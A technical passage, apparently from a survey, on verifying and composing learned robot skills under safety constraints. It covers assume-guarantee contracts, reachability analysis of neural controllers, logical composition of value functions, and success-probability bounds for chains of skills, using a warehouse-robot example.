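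Suppose the warehouse robot has no load sensor. The planner calls Recharge only when a load record reads "empty". The record tracks pickups and put-downs. As a correction, it also switches to "empty" whenever the planner calls Recharge, because the planner does that only when the robot is empty. Each contract is true. If the record is correct, the planner calls Recharge only when the robot is empty, and if the planner calls Recharge only when the robot is empty, the record is correct. But when a loaded robot is at the depot, the call and the correction can happen in the same step, each justified by the other, and the robot can drive into the bay still loaded.

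The argument becomes sound if both guarantees hold at the start and each component relies only on what the other did at earlier steps. A broken safety property always has a first bad step, so if either guarantee later failed, both would have held until the first failure. The component that failed would then have broken its contract while its assumption was true, which contradicts the proof of that contract. In the example, the planner would have to read the record from before the current step, when its value was still "carrying".

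The delay does not help with liveness properties, because their violations have no first bad step. If two robots at opposite ends of the corridor each guarantee to enter once the other has come through, both can wait forever without violating their contracts.

The contract rule for skills is also circular when the robot repeats Fetch, Drop and Recharge all day, since each skill relies on the one before it. This is harmless because each skill relies on something that has already happened, and condition 1 checks the start. Without condition 1, an operator could switch on a robot that already holds a drum at the depot and call Recharge, even if all the inclusion checks had passed. Some methods for teams of agents use circular contracts on purpose, including the one in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The section on shields discusses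 these methods.

### Verifying one neural skill

Condition 2 is simple to check on an eight-cell map. A real skill is usually a neural network that reads continuous measurements, and its entry condition contains infinitely many states. The usual method is to follow all of them at once. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one of the main tools, combines the policy π and the dynamics *f* into one function:

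$$g(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$$

In a closed loop, the policy's action changes the state, and the new state determines the next action. The verifier starts with a set of states $X_0$, such as a box that covers the entry condition, and computes a set $\hat{X}_1$ that is guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach in one step. It then repeats this from $\hat{X}_1$, and so on, so that the sets form a "tube" around all possible runs. As *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) explains, the system is safe for the steps the tube covers if the tube never touches the set of failure states. For a contract, the verifier must also show that every run stops inside the exit condition.

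Computing the exact sets is generally intractable, so the verifier computes over-approximations, each somewhat larger than the true set and containing it. If the model is right, the verifier never passes an unsafe skill, but it may fail to prove that a safe one is safe. Each step starts from the enlarged set of the step before, so the excess can grow quickly.

Suppose a robot is *x* metres from the centre of its lane, and its network moves it halfway back to the centre at each step, by $u = -x/2$. If it starts within one metre of the centre, the true range of *x* halves at every step. A crude verifier computes the range of *u* separately, as −0.5 to 0.5, and adds it to the range of *x*, which gives −1.5 to 1.5. This calculation leaves out the fact that *u* is negative when *x* is positive. After ten steps, the verifier can only bound the robot to within 58 metres of the centre, when the robot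 is really within a millimetre.

Better methods keep such connections for longer. The alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial treats policy and dynamics as one calculation. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) distinguishes a "concrete" analysis, which computes a new set after every step, from a "symbolic" one, which handles several steps together. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (2026) also covers the time between control decisions. It bounds the network's possible outputs, then follows the continuous motion while the robot holds each output constant, so the tube includes collisions that begin and end between two decisions.

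Computing reachable sets more precisely takes more time and memory. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method that can compute the sets exactly for a certain class of networks, but the sets' complexity grows with the size of the starting set, the size of the network and the number of steps. To keep that complexity under a chosen limit, the method over-approximates the sets instead.

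An invariant avoids long tubes because it needs a proof for only one step. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023), Zhou and Tripakis split that proof into two checks using a "bridge predicate", a condition on the network's output. The first check shows that the network's output satisfies the bridge from any state in the proposed invariant. The second shows, without involving the network, that any output satisfying the bridge keeps the environment in the invariant. They found that two separate checks scale much better than a single one. The method still requires a suitable invariant, and there may be no practical way to find one for a large network with many inputs.

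### A racing car on any track

The fullest demonstration of the contract rule on neural skills is *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021). *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) had already verified a neural controller for a small autonomous racing car on a track with only 90-degree right turns. The aim in 2021 was to prove that a simulated car would not hit a wall on any track built from five kinds of segment: a straight, and left and right turns of 90 and 120 degrees.

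The simulated car drives at up to 2.4 metres per second along a track 1.5 metres wide. Ten times a second, a neural network takes the distance to the walls along 21 laser rays and sets the steering angle. The team trained only two driving policies, one for each of the two right-turn angles. They mirrored these policies for left turns and used the 90-degree policy on straights as well. The car has no map, so six more small networks estimate which kind of segment it is in.

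Their proof has the same structure as the contract rule. From every state in a segment's entry region, the car must reach the exit region without touching a wall, and each exit region must lie inside the entry region of every segment that could follow. They also require the car to reach the exit within a bounded time, so they prove liveness too, meaning that the car eventually completes any finite series of segments. To find candidate regions, a program ran simulations and looked for the smallest boxes consistent with the results. A separate verifier then had to prove that the boxes met the conditions.

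Any segment may follow any other, so all five ended up with the same small entry region. The car has to enter each segment within a strip 8 centimetres wide and 24 centimetres long, pointing within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead, at exactly 2.4 metres per second. The verifier used slightly larger boxes to allow for its over-approximation.

Even so, the tubes grew too fast to follow from the whole region at once, so the team cut the region into 1,000 pieces for each turn and verified each piece separately.

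| Segment | Pieces | Average time per piece |
|---|---|---|
| 90-degree right turn | 1,000 | 5.8 hours |
| 90-degree left turn | 1,000 | 7.1 hours |
| 120-degree right turn | 1,000 | 12.2 hours |
| 120-degree left turn | 1,000 | 11.4 hours |
| Straight, from the entry region | 20 | 0.9 hours |
| Straight, repeating part | 1 | 2.4 minutes |

Verifying the four turns took about 36,500 hours of computing, or nineteen days on the team's 80-core machine if each piece used one core. Only about 5% of that time was spent on the neural networks. Much of the rest was spent on the laser readings. When a set of possible positions is wide enough for one ray to hit either of two walls, the verifier has to follow both cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially. Some pieces split into more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours. The wider turns were the hardest to verify because they have more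 open space and need sharper steering, to which the network's output is more sensitive.

Ivanov and colleagues also verified a version of the car with access to its exact position. Although its entry region was wider, verifying the 90-degree right turn took only 24 pieces of about four minutes each. The total was less than two hours, compared with 5,800 hours for the car with lasers.

Straights can have any length, so no tube of fixed length covers them all. The team looked for an invariant region, but the car tends to drift slightly out of any convenient one before the network steers it back. They proved instead that the car keeps returning to a smaller region and stays within safe limits between returns.

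The networks that identify the segment can cause the same problem as interruption. A sharp turn can look like a straight when its corner is beyond the lasers' five-metre range, so the car may use the wrong driving policy for part of a segment. The proof covers the complete controller, including all possible misidentifications, which is one reason for the branching.

After one set of proofs, a new track made of the five segments needs no retraining or further verification. However, the team trained the skills for this purpose. They designed the rewards so that the car would leave each segment near the middle of the lane, and repeated the process three or four times with different rewards until the verification succeeded. Skills trained separately, without a common entry region in mind, might fail the inclusion checks at every join.

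### Since 2021

*Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (2022) takes trained controllers and a task written in temporal logic, then searches for an order of the controllers that completes the task from every state in a given starting set. *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (2023) has the same aim for systems with unknown and partly random dynamics, where the order must succeed with probability one. Both search for an order for one task at a time, so each new task requires a new search, whereas the racing-car proof covers every order in advance.

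Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, return to the racing car and greatly reduce the computing time. They replace the geometry of each laser ray with a table of how often the network misjudges each state, and simplify the car's motion to moves on a grid. Preparing all the segments takes about six minutes. Every segment again uses one condition for both entry and exit, so the result holds for segments in any order. However, the method only bounds the probability of a crash, while the earlier one ruled a crash out.

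Robotics papers from 2026 often use entry and exit conditions without proving condition 2. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) trains each skill from states in which the previous skill finished successfully in simulation. This makes the transitions between skills more reliable, but the training states are only a sample of those that satisfy the exit condition, and the evidence is a success rate. A skill that follows a new predecessor may also start in states it was never trained from. For software agents, *SkillOps* (2026) records a precondition for each skill and links two skills when the output of one can meet part of the precondition of the other. Such a link shows that the second skill may be able to run, but it doesn't show that the pair satisfies a safety constraint.

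*Rapid On-Robot Learning for Dynamic Manipulation Skills* (2026) comes closer to an inclusion check. Its juggling robot computes in advance a set of arm states that can all be reached from one another, and its planner may end a throw or a catch only in that set. This guarantees that a feasible movement to the next skill exists, but not that the arm can finish it in the time available, so the robot may still miss the ball.

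## Combining skills by logic without retraining

The contract rule controls only the order in which skills run, without changing the skills themselves. Merging their value functions instead produces a new policy, which the original skills' contracts do not cover. Any guarantee for that policy has to follow from the arithmetic that combines the values.

### "Or", "and" and "not"

In the Boolean task algebra of Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, each skill stores a score $Q(s,g,a)$ for taking action *a* in state *s* on the way to stopping at goal *g*. Stopping is an action of its own, so an agent can walk through a goal without stopping there. The tasks differ only in which goals earn the high reward. For two tasks *A* and *B*, the combined scores are

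$$Q_{A \vee B} = \max(Q_A, Q_B) \qquad Q_{A \wedge B} = \min(Q_A, Q_B) \qquad Q_{\neg A} = (Q_{\max} + Q_{\min}) - Q_A$$

Here $Q_{\max}$ is the value function for a task in which every goal earns the high reward, and $Q_{\min}$ is the value function for one in which every goal earns the low reward. For any single goal, $Q_A$ equals one of these two. Subtracting $Q_A$ from their sum leaves the other, so "not" swaps the high-reward and low-reward goals.

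Suppose the possible goals in the warehouse are the yard, the bay and the charger. Each move lowers the score by 0.1, stopping at a right goal raises it by 1, and stopping at a wrong goal lowers it by 0.1. The table gives the best score for each goal when the robot is at the depot.

| Task | Stop in the yard | Stop in the bay | Stop at the charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay | −0.2 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Not bay | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
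| Charger | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Charger and not bay | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

For "charger and not bay", the robot picks the highest score in the last row, 0.8, and heads for the charger. But that is the score of the two-move route through the bay, while the corridor route would score 0.5. "Not bay" lowers the score for stopping in the bay, not for passing through it.

In *Run-Time Task Composition with Safety Semantics*, Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2024) illustrate the same problem with a refuse truck that must stay out of residential areas while it carries hazardous waste. Under the original "not", the truck only has to avoid ending its route in a residential area. One could add "carrying hazardous waste" to the state and forbid those areas whenever it is true, but they point out that this scales badly as the conditions become more complex.

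### Skill Machines: recording what the agent passed through

In *Skill Machines*, Nangue Tasse and colleagues add a flag to the state for each fact that some task might forbid. Each flag is off at first, turns on when its fact changes from false to true or from true to false, and then stays on. The flags are part of the goal at which the agent stops, so "at the charger with the bay flag off" and "at the charger with the bay flag on" are different goals. "Not" still applies only to the state in which the agent stops, but that state now includes a record of which of these facts changed along the way.

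When a new task arrives, the method builds a policy in four steps:

1. A program translates the temporal-logic formula into an automaton and gives a reward of 1 to the transitions that complete the task.
2. A planning calculation called value iteration finds the value of every transition. A transition that makes the task impossible has a value of zero.
3. In each automaton state, the condition on the most valuable transition becomes the thing to reach, and the conditions on the zero-value transitions become the things to avoid.
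4. The method combines the stored skills with maximum, minimum and "not" to get one composed skill for each automaton state. The flags go off again whenever the automaton changes state.

For the task of reaching the charger without taking a drum into the bay, the result would be:

| Automaton state | To reach | To avoid | Composed skill | Route from the depot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Charger | Nothing | Charger | Through the bay |
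| Carrying | Charger | Bay | Charger and not bay flag | Along the corridor |

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove two theorems about this construction. First, for any such task, some choice of composed skills reproduces the optimal policy. Second, the four steps yield a policy that completes the task and keeps its constraints, though perhaps not by the shortest route. Both theorems assume optimal value functions and deterministic dynamics. The second also assumes that the condition on every automaton transition can be achieved from every state of the environment.

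This last assumption has to cover the constraint as well as the goal. If the corridor is closed, a loaded robot can still reach the charger, but only with the bay flag on, so no action leads to "charger with the flag off". Since the rewards are 1 for the right goal and 0 for everything else, every action has a value of zero, and the move into the bay ties with all the others.

The paper includes two tests in which reachability fails. In a grid-world office, the team turned one of the coffee locations into a trap that the agent could not leave. The composed policy sends the agent to the nearest coffee, so the agent failed to deliver any when the trap was the nearest location. In the second test, the procedure picked a condition that required two facts to be true in the same cell, and no such cell existed. The agent failed completely, although the task was possible. Further training fixed both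 failures, but zero-shot recombination does not allow it.

A drawback of the flags is that each one doubles the number of states. A video-game test with five flags had 32 times as many states as the game alone.

### Penalties for passing through a region

Leahy and colleagues leave the state alone and penalise the agent for what it passes through. They call a path "pure" if the agent enters no labelled region before the goal. When no pure path exists, they distinguish two kinds of compromise:

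- A **minimum-violation path** reaches the goal through as few other regions as possible, whichever regions they are.
- A **prioritised-safety path** never enters the regions that the task forbids, and enters as few of the others as possible.

A hierarchy of penalties is meant to make the agent learn such paths. Each level is η times worse than the one before, where η is at least the number of moves in the longest detour the agent might need. The total penalty for a long detour is then always smaller than a single penalty from a worse level. The right-hand column uses a step reward of −0.1 and η = 10.

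| Event | Reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary move | $r$ | −0.1 |
| Passing through a region that is not the goal | $\eta r$ | −1 |
| Passing through a forbidden region | $\eta^2 r$ | −10 |
| Stopping at a goal that does not satisfy the task | $\eta^2 r$ | −10 |
| Stopping anywhere other than the goal it was heading for | $\eta^3 r$ | −100 |

The formula for "not" still works for minimum-violation skills, because a task and its negation differ only in the reward for stopping. Prioritised safety also changes the penalties along the path, so engineers must train a separate avoidance skill for each region that a task might forbid.

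Take the loaded robot at the depot, with the task "charger and not bay" and a reward of 1 for stopping at the charger. These are its totals under prioritised safety:

| Choice | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor to the charger | 1 − 5 × 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Bay to the charger | 1 − 10 − 0.1 | −9.1 |
| Stop in the yard | −0.1 − 10 | −10.1 |
| Stop at the depot | −100 | −100 |

The robot correctly takes the corridor. Suppose instead that the corridor was already closed when the engineers trained the skills. (If it closed afterwards, the robot would still head towards it because of the stored scores.) The best remaining total is −9.1, so the robot carries its drum through the bay. The agent will accept a penalty when every alternative scores worse, so a penalty does not prohibit an action.

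Raising the multiplier does not stop the robot from crossing the bay. With η = 100, crossing scores −999.1 and stopping in the yard scores −1,000.1. Both penalties grow with η², so crossing still scores higher by exactly the reward for reaching the charger. If the bay were two cells wide, crossing it would score −19.1 with the original multiplier, and the robot would stop in the yard instead. Making only the crossing penalty much larger would have the same effect on this map, but Leahy and colleagues' hierarchy sets the two penalties equal. Leahy and colleagues also state that their proof for combined avoidance skills holds only if a path free of forbidden regions exists.

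The penalties can also make the robot too cautious. An empty robot is allowed in the bay, but it is still penalised for entering because the bay is a labelled region other than its goal. The short route through the bay scores −0.1 and the corridor scores 0.5, so the robot takes the corridor even when it is empty.

### Why two avoidance skills can loop for ever

Combining two avoidance skills can leave the agent stuck even when a safe route exists. Imagine a lobby two cells wide. The left cell has a door to office C, the right cell has a door to office D, and both offices lead to the exit. A longer route to the exit, through storeroom E, takes six moves from either cell. The agent must reach the exit without entering C or D.

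With the same penalties as before, the skill "not C" charges 10 for crossing C and 1 for crossing D or E. The skill "not D" charges 10 for D and 1 for C or E. These are the scores for a robot in the left cell:

| Action | "Not C" | "Not D" | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter C | −9.1 | −0.1 | −9.1 |
| Step right | −0.2 | −0.3 | **−0.3** |
| Set off towards E | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

The robot steps right. In the right cell the situation is the mirror image, so it steps left, and it goes on moving between the two cells for ever. (Including the skill for the exit itself does not change the minimum.)

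The route through E is the only safe one, but it is not the best route for either skill. The best route is through D for "not C" and through C for "not D". A value function stores only the value of the best continuation after each action, so each skill's score for setting off towards E is based on the robot turning back and using one of the doors. The minimum of the two scores therefore contains no information about a route that satisfies both skills.

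Leahy and colleagues built a grid in which an agent had to reach a goal region while avoiding regions C and D. From some cells, the only acceptable route crossed a third region, E. Minimum-violation skills took the agent through D. Combining two separate skills, one for avoiding C and one for avoiding D, made it alternate between two cells. A single skill trained to avoid both took it through E to the goal.

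The looping agent never enters C or D, so it keeps the safety constraint and fails only the liveness part of the task.

To rule out loops, Leahy and colleagues assume one of two things. The first is that the agent uses only one learned avoidance skill at a time. That skill may cover several regions, but engineers must have trained it for that exact combination. Five regions have 26 combinations of two or more, and a prohibition that nobody foresaw requires new training. The second is that the agent never has to cross more than a known number of other regions, and that its value function stores extra paths for those cases. This allows new combinations of prohibitions but requires a larger value function. Many combinations of avoidance skills worked without either assumption in their experiments, but they chose the looping example to show that no general guarantee is possible without one.

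### Planning over regions first

A merged value function always has a highest-scoring action, even when every action is bad. A planner can instead detect that no safe route exists and reject the task before the robot moves. *Comp-LTL* (Bergeron, Serlin and Leahy, 2024) adds such a planner to minimum-violation skills.

Their planner works on a graph. Each region of the map is a node, and each edge between neighbouring regions carries the names of the skills that would take the agent across it. The difficulty is that a skill can have several possible destinations. If two rooms contain a blue object, the planner cannot tell which one the skill "blue" will reach. The method removes this uncertainty in three steps:

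1. It merges branches of the graph that have identical labels.
2. If two exits from a region carry the same skill, it keeps only the one closer to that skill's goal. If they are equally close, it removes the skill from both.
3. It removes a skill from the exits of any region where the agent already satisfies that skill, because the agent would stay where it is.

After this pruning, each skill leads from a region to at most one neighbour. The planner pairs the graph with the task's automaton and searches for a path that completes the task. Bergeron and colleagues sketch a proof that the agent will follow any path the planner finds. In the warehouse with the corridor closed, every path from the depot to the charger would pass through the bay, so the search would fail for a loaded robot. The pruning can also make the planner reject tasks the robot could do. If two chargers were equally far away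 in different directions, the planner could not use the skill "charger" from that region.

The method was tested on four tasks in a simulated game with coloured shapes. The measure was the number of objects the agent picked up that neither the task nor the current skill called for.

| Method | Unwanted objects over four tasks |
|---|---|
| Comp-LTL | 0 |
| Comp-LTL with the original Boolean skills | 1 |
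| Reward machines, retrained for each task | 3 |

These totals are too small to estimate a violation rate, and a total of zero does not always mean success. On the task "reach something blue and never touch a square", for example, the original Boolean skills picked up nothing unsafe but never reached anything blue. The time saving was much clearer, as Comp-LTL handled each new task in less than 0.06 seconds, while retraining took between 22 minutes and eight and a half hours. However, the skills with penalties took about a third longer to train initially.

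### Exact values and trained networks

All the theorems above assume skills that are optimal in every state. A trained neural network only approximates an optimal value function, but some error is harmless. If every score is within ε of its true value, the maximum or minimum of several scores is also within ε of its true value. The merged policy therefore still picks the best action wherever that action's true merged score exceeds every other action's by more than 2ε.

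For the loaded robot at the depot, the corridor is worth 9.6 more than the bay under prioritised safety, so errors of up to 4.8 would not send it into the bay. The margin can be far smaller in Skill Machines, because the reward is at most 1 and is discounted with distance. With a discount factor of 0.9, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues used in the grid-world office, a charger fifty moves away is worth less than 0.006, so errors of 0.003 could make entering the bay look just as good. With 0.99, which they used with neural networks, the same charger is worth about 0.61.

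Large penalties widen the margin but make learning harder. Leahy and colleagues report that their penalties slowed convergence, and in one environment they first had to train the agent to reach its goals without penalties. None of these papers bounds the error of a trained network in every state. A verifier like those used on single skills could in principle check a merged policy, but it would have to check a new policy for each new formula.

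The evidence for trained networks therefore comes from tests, and the early tests reveal little about safety. Nangue Tasse and colleagues ran each of four video-game tasks 100 times with neural-network skills and reported average rewards close to the best possible. The composed policies sometimes failed on the two hardest tasks, one of which was to pick up blue objects or squares but never blue squares. The averages don't show whether the policies broke a constraint or just didn't finish the task. In the office tests, the agent also took a random action 10% of the time, even during evaluation, so a broken decoration could have come from a random action rather than the composed policy.

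Leahy and colleagues tested neural networks in a game with image observations and in a three-dimensional physics simulation. They show example paths from the best of four training runs but give no violation rates. For the physics demonstration, they trained the agent for another million steps on the exact layout shown.

### Training one policy to avoid anything

Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, report violation rates for GenZ-LTL, a method that trains a single network to handle any subgoal instead of merging value functions. A subgoal is one thing to reach and a set of things to avoid. During training, the subgoals are random. For a new task, the task's automaton supplies them one at a time.

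The network's sensor readings also depend on the subgoal. Suppose a robot has one set of distance readings for each colour of zone. The method passes on the readings for the zone to reach, and merges those for all the zones to avoid by keeping the shortest distance in each direction. The network then receives only the distances to what it should reach and what it should avoid, without the zones' colours, so it can treat "reach blue, avoid green" and "reach green, avoid blue" as the same problem.

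To discourage violations, Guo and colleagues use a second value function, which records the worst moment of a run:

$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \max_t h(s_t)$$

The function *h* is positive in a forbidden zone and zero or negative elsewhere, so a run is safe exactly when $V_h$, the maximum of *h* over the run, is at most zero. Ideally, the policy would keep $V_h$ at or below zero from every starting state where some policy can do so. Nobody knows in advance which states those are, so the training algorithm uses an approximation in which the weight on violations depends on the state. The trained network has learned to avoid violations, but there is no proof that it always will.

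Guo and colleagues trained five networks for each environment and ran each one 100 times on every task.

| Environment | Tasks that can finish | Endless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Small grid with letters in random places | 0% on all eight | 0% on all three |
| Simulated robot among coloured zones | 0% to 2% on eight tasks | 7%, 3% and 3% |

These figures compare well with earlier methods. DeepLTL, which trains on whole sequences of subgoals, broke the constraint in 39%, 38% and 13% of runs on the same three endless tasks with the robot. But a measured rate of zero doesn't rule out rare violations. A hundred runs without a violation show, with 95% confidence, only that one network's violation probability is below about 3%.

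The endless tasks ran ten times as long as a training episode, which may explain their higher rates. A 0.7% risk over the length of one episode adds up to about 7% over ten.

GenZ-LTL can also give up on a subgoal it has not reached in time and try another. Guo and colleagues call this sound because the agent keeps avoiding the forbidden zones while it tries, but this holds only for runs in which the network does avoid them.

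### Safe-Comp and the claim "never violated"

In the abstract of *Safe and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Logical Policy Composition*, Chen, Belardinelli and Goodall (2026) make the stronger claim that their method, Safe-Comp, ensures that safety rules are "never violated".

Safe-Comp trains two versions of every skill. The direct version takes the shortest route to its goal, and the safe version also avoids all other labelled regions. When a task arrives, the method combines the direct versions and follows the resulting policy across the map. Wherever the next move would break the constraint, it substitutes the safe version's move. It then plans a route through the task's automaton with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method.

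In a test with nine rooms, the agent had to reach one room while avoiding another. The shortest safe route took 25 steps, the combined policy took 28, and the safe version alone took 30. Chen and colleagues show example routes like this one for several grid worlds and a simple three-dimensional world, but they do not report violation rates.

The body of the paper attaches several conditions to the claim:

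- The environment must stay exactly as it was during training, and every action must have a predictable result.
- Every fact in the task must correspond to a region of the environment.
- The safe version of each skill must really be safe, with no dead ends or loops. Training may fail to find such a version.
- The regions to reach and the regions to avoid must have unlabelled space between them. If they touch, the safe version may not learn to avoid one on the way to the other.

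The warehouse does not meet the last condition because the bay is right next to the charger. The claim "never violated" therefore means that a combined policy is safe if the parts treated as safe are in fact safe and the world matches the training map. Elsewhere the paper describes the aim as safety "with best effort", which is closer to what it shows.

If the other conditions hold and the map is finite, a simpler way to get a certificate is to check every run. A fixed policy in a predictable world produces only one run from each starting state, so a program can follow each run until it stops or repeats a state, and report any violation. The warehouse has only sixteen states, so this check would take a moment, and it would work even if the safe versions of the skills were faulty.

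### Choosing among movements while the robot runs

Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026) recombine skills on a more realistic robot arm in *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*. They train a policy on demonstrations of separate behaviours, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. At each decision, the policy proposes several short movements. A second network predicts which facts each movement would make true, and the task's automaton scores the movements by how close these predicted results bring the task to completion. The robot makes the highest-scoring movement and repeats the process.

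The arm completed 94.3% of runs on six combined tasks that did not appear in the demonstrations, in a simulated kitchen-like setting with a drawer, a sliding door, a button and a switch. When a safety constraint is given only with the task, an optional step predicts the arm's path with a learned model and adjusts the chosen movement to shift the path away from violations. The team ran each of three such tasks 50 times and counted the runs that completed the task and satisfied the constraint.

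| Constraint | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of a region while turning off the switch | 42% | 98% |
| Hold the gripper at an angle while moving the door | 0% | 82% |
| Keep the gripper open while closing the drawer | 0% | 98% |

The adjustment raised the average success rate from 14% to 92.7%. The remaining 7.3% includes unfinished tasks as well as violations, so the violation rate could be lower. Zoellner and colleagues say they do not guarantee that the robot will satisfy every task, because it looks only one event ahead.

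The scoring rule can also lead the robot to risk a violation. It averages the scores of the predicted outcomes, with 1 for completing the task, 0 for an irreversible violation and something in between for partial progress. Suppose that being one step from completion scores 0.9. A movement with a 95% chance of completing the task and a 5% chance of violating the constraint scores 0.95. A movement that leads safely to the last step scores 0.9, so the robot chooses the riskier movement.

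The predictions can also be wrong for combinations of facts, because the method treats each fact as independent of the others. In the warehouse, the network might assign a 50% probability to both "in the bay" and "carrying a drum". The method would then calculate a 25% chance of a violation. The true chance is 50% if the robot enters the bay only when it is carrying a drum, and zero if it enters only when it is empty.

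## Chains of skills that can each fail

The contract rule covers skills that keep the constraint on every possible run. Many learned skills can't guarantee this, because wheels slip, grippers drop things and people get in the way. A weaker contract gives each skill *i* a success probability $p_i$, which means that from every state in its entry condition, the skill has at least a $p_i$ chance of reaching its exit condition within a time limit without breaking the constraint. The inclusion checks between exit and entry conditions stay the same.

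### The product bound

If a planner runs *n* such skills in a row, and each exit condition lies inside the next entry condition, then

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ skills finish safely}) \;\ge\; p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

The proof uses the same induction as the contract rule. The first skill starts in its entry condition, so it finishes safely with probability at least $p_1$. Whenever the first *k* skills have finished safely, the next skill starts in its entry condition. Its exact starting state may depend on the run so far, but from any state in that condition it finishes safely with probability at least $p_{k+1}$. The bound for the whole chain is therefore the product of the bounds for its skills.

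The proof does not require the skills to fail independently. Fetch may leave the robot badly placed for Drop, but Drop's success probability already accounts for the worst state in which Fetch may stop. The state must, however, include everything that affects a skill's chance of success. If a worn wheel makes every skill more likely to fail but the state doesn't record the wear, success probabilities measured with good wheels no longer apply.

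The table gives the bound for chains of equally reliable skills.

| Success probability of each skill | 5 skills | 50 skills | 500 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.951 | 0.605 | 0.007 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.951 | 0.606 |
| 0.9998 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.905 |

For an agent to finish a fifty-skill job with probability 0.99, each skill must succeed with probability of about 0.9998, or fail about once in 5,000 runs. A quick way to estimate this failure rate is to divide the permitted failure probability for the whole job, 0.01, by the number of skills.

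The bound treats all failures the same, although a robot that runs out of time may not have broken any constraint. Suppose that each skill finishes safely with probability 0.99, runs out of time with probability 0.009, and breaks the constraint with probability 0.001. If the robot can safely stop and wait for help after running out of time, a fifty-skill job finishes safely in 60.5% of runs, ends with the robot waiting in 35.5%, and breaks the constraint in about 4%. A certificate for the safety constraint alone can therefore be much stronger than the product suggests, as long as it has separate figures for the two kinds of failure.

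### Why an average over entry states is not enough

The contract requires a success probability of at least *p* from every entry state. An average of *p* over those states is a weaker condition and does not imply the product bound.

Suppose that an unloaded warehouse robot always completes Recharge from seven of the eight cells, but gets stuck on the gate 8% of the time when it starts from the eighth, the yard. Testers who start it in a random cell will measure a success probability of 0.99. More tests of this kind would not reveal the problem, because 0.99 is the correct average. But whenever the robot runs Fetch, Drop and Recharge in that order, it starts Recharge from the yard, where its success probability is 0.92. The chance that fifty such calls all succeed is 1.5%, whereas multiplying the averages gives 60.5%.

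### Planning with success probabilities

A single product covers one fixed sequence. A planner that can choose among several routes needs to compare them. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) does this with a small Markov decision process called the high-level model. Environment states from which exactly the same skills can start count as one state of the model, which also has a goal state and a failure state. Each action is a whole skill *c*, which leads to the state containing its exit condition with probability $p_c$ and to the failure state otherwise.

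Each skill in the model has only one possible successor because the composability rule described earlier requires every exit condition to lie wholly inside or wholly outside each entry condition. The model is "parametric" because the numbers $p_c$ can be left unspecified at first. A program can then set them from measurements or calculate what they would need to be.

The main theorem extends the product bound to any plan in this model. If every skill succeeds with probability at least $p_c$ from each of its entry states, the real system reaches the target with at least the probability that the model predicts. Neary and colleagues prove this by considering each route through the model to the target. A route's probability in the model is the product of the probabilities of the planner's choices and the skills' successes along it, and the real system follows the same route with at least that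 probability. No run follows two different routes, so adding the probabilities of all the routes gives the bound.

The theorem is about reaching a target, so it covers safety only if breaking the constraint makes the target unreachable, as in the test environment, where touching lava ends the task in failure. For a constraint that depends on earlier events, taking the product with a safety automaton also makes the target unreachable after a violation. The model is also pessimistic, since a skill that runs out of time ends the whole job, even if another skill could have taken over.

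### Working out how reliable each skill must be

The high-level model can also be used to work backward from a required success probability for the whole task to a target $p_c$ for each skill. A program searches for the targets with the smallest total for which some plan still meets the requirement. Training then goes to the skill furthest below its target. If a skill uses up its training budget, its measured success rate becomes the upper limit on its target, and the program solves the problem again. When no solution remains, the designer can allow more training or divide the task into smaller skills.

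Neary and colleagues tested this in a labyrinth where the agent needed a 0.95 probability of reaching the goal without touching lava. There were 1,600 possible combinations of the agent's position and orientation, and 10% of its actions had the effect of a different action. The agent had twelve skills, each for crossing one part of the labyrinth.

The program first chose the shortest route, which ran through the lava rooms and needed four skills. Their target success rates, rounded, were 0.97, 0.97, 1 and 1. One of the skills that had to cross a lava room succeeded only 88% of the time after using its full budget of 500,000 training steps. The program then switched to a longer route that avoided the lava and used five skills, each with a target of 0.99. The product of the five targets is 0.951, just above the requirement.

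The agent met the requirement after fewer than two million training steps, without training the skills that neither route needed. A single policy for the whole labyrinth took about thirty million steps. Neary and colleagues caution that this comparison isn't fair, because their method starts with the entry and exit conditions already given.

The results were similar in two harder versions. In one, the agent had only a camera-like image of its immediate surroundings. The skill for the difficult lava room reached 94%, the model predicted 91% for the whole task, and the program again changed route. In the other, the agent rolled a ball through a physics simulation. The composed system met the requirement after 450,000 steps, while a single policy had not met it after 13 million.

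### Proved bounds and sampled estimates

The theorem is proved, but the success probabilities that Neary and colleagues put into it are estimates. After training a skill, they ran it 300 times from randomly chosen entry states and used the fraction of successes. That fraction estimates the average success probability across entry states, but the theorem needs the lowest. They acknowledge that their method gives only a rough estimate of the lowest probability, particularly in the physics version, where each skill has infinitely many entry states.

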